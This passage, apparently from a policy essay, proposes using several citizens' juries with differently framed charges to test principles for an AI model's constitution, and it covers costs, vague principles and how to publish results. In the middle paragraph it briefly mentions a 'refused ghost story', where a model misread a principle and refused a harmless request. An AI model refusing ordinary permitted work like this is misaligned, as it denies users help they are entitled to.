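The screen is more useful when framing makes a difference. Suppose 80% of informed people would support a principle under one charge but only 50% under the other. A single jury with the favourable charge would almost certainly adopt it, but all four juries would do so only about 16% of the time. If the principle failed, the developer wouldn't know whether the charge, the witnesses or chance was the cause, but would know not to present the principle as settled.

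Four juries would cost £28,800 in fees at the £400 per juror that the English projects paid in 2016. Venues, staff and recruitment would cost much more, and Fulay and colleagues note that a single citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A second team of witnesses would roughly double the work of finding speakers. The two charges should come from people who disagree about the problem, because if the same office writes both, the charges may share the assumption that most needs testing.

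Vague principles would pass this screen most easily. Hardly anyone could oppose the 2023 constitution's instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities", but it settles nothing. Before adopting a principle, the developer should therefore find cases where it would change the model's answer and ask jurors whether they prefer the new answer. This test would also catch errors like the refused ghost story, because jurors would see how the model had interpreted their words. An extra day for 18 jurors would cost about £2,400 at the rate paid for the three-day Manchester juries.

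Some precautions take little effort. The organisers of an online exercise could randomly give participants different sets of starter statements and see which principles reached the final list with both. They could also publish the rules for merging and selecting statements before anyone votes, which would bring the exercise closer to L2. But they would then have to follow those rules even if they later found an obvious mistake, unless they had also set out a procedure for exceptions.

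For principles that fail the screen, the developer should publish each jury's votes, the reasons on each side and each jury's charge. The developer still has to decide how the model behaves when the question comes up. If the choice mainly affects the user, the developer can let the user decide. If it affects someone else, such as a job applicant, the developer has to pick a default and explain it. This exposes the developer to criticism that it could avoid by announcing that the public had decided, and some developers may not accept that. A rule that protects a small minority also shouldn't depend on winning four majorities, so the developer would need to take some protections from human rights law instead of from the juries.
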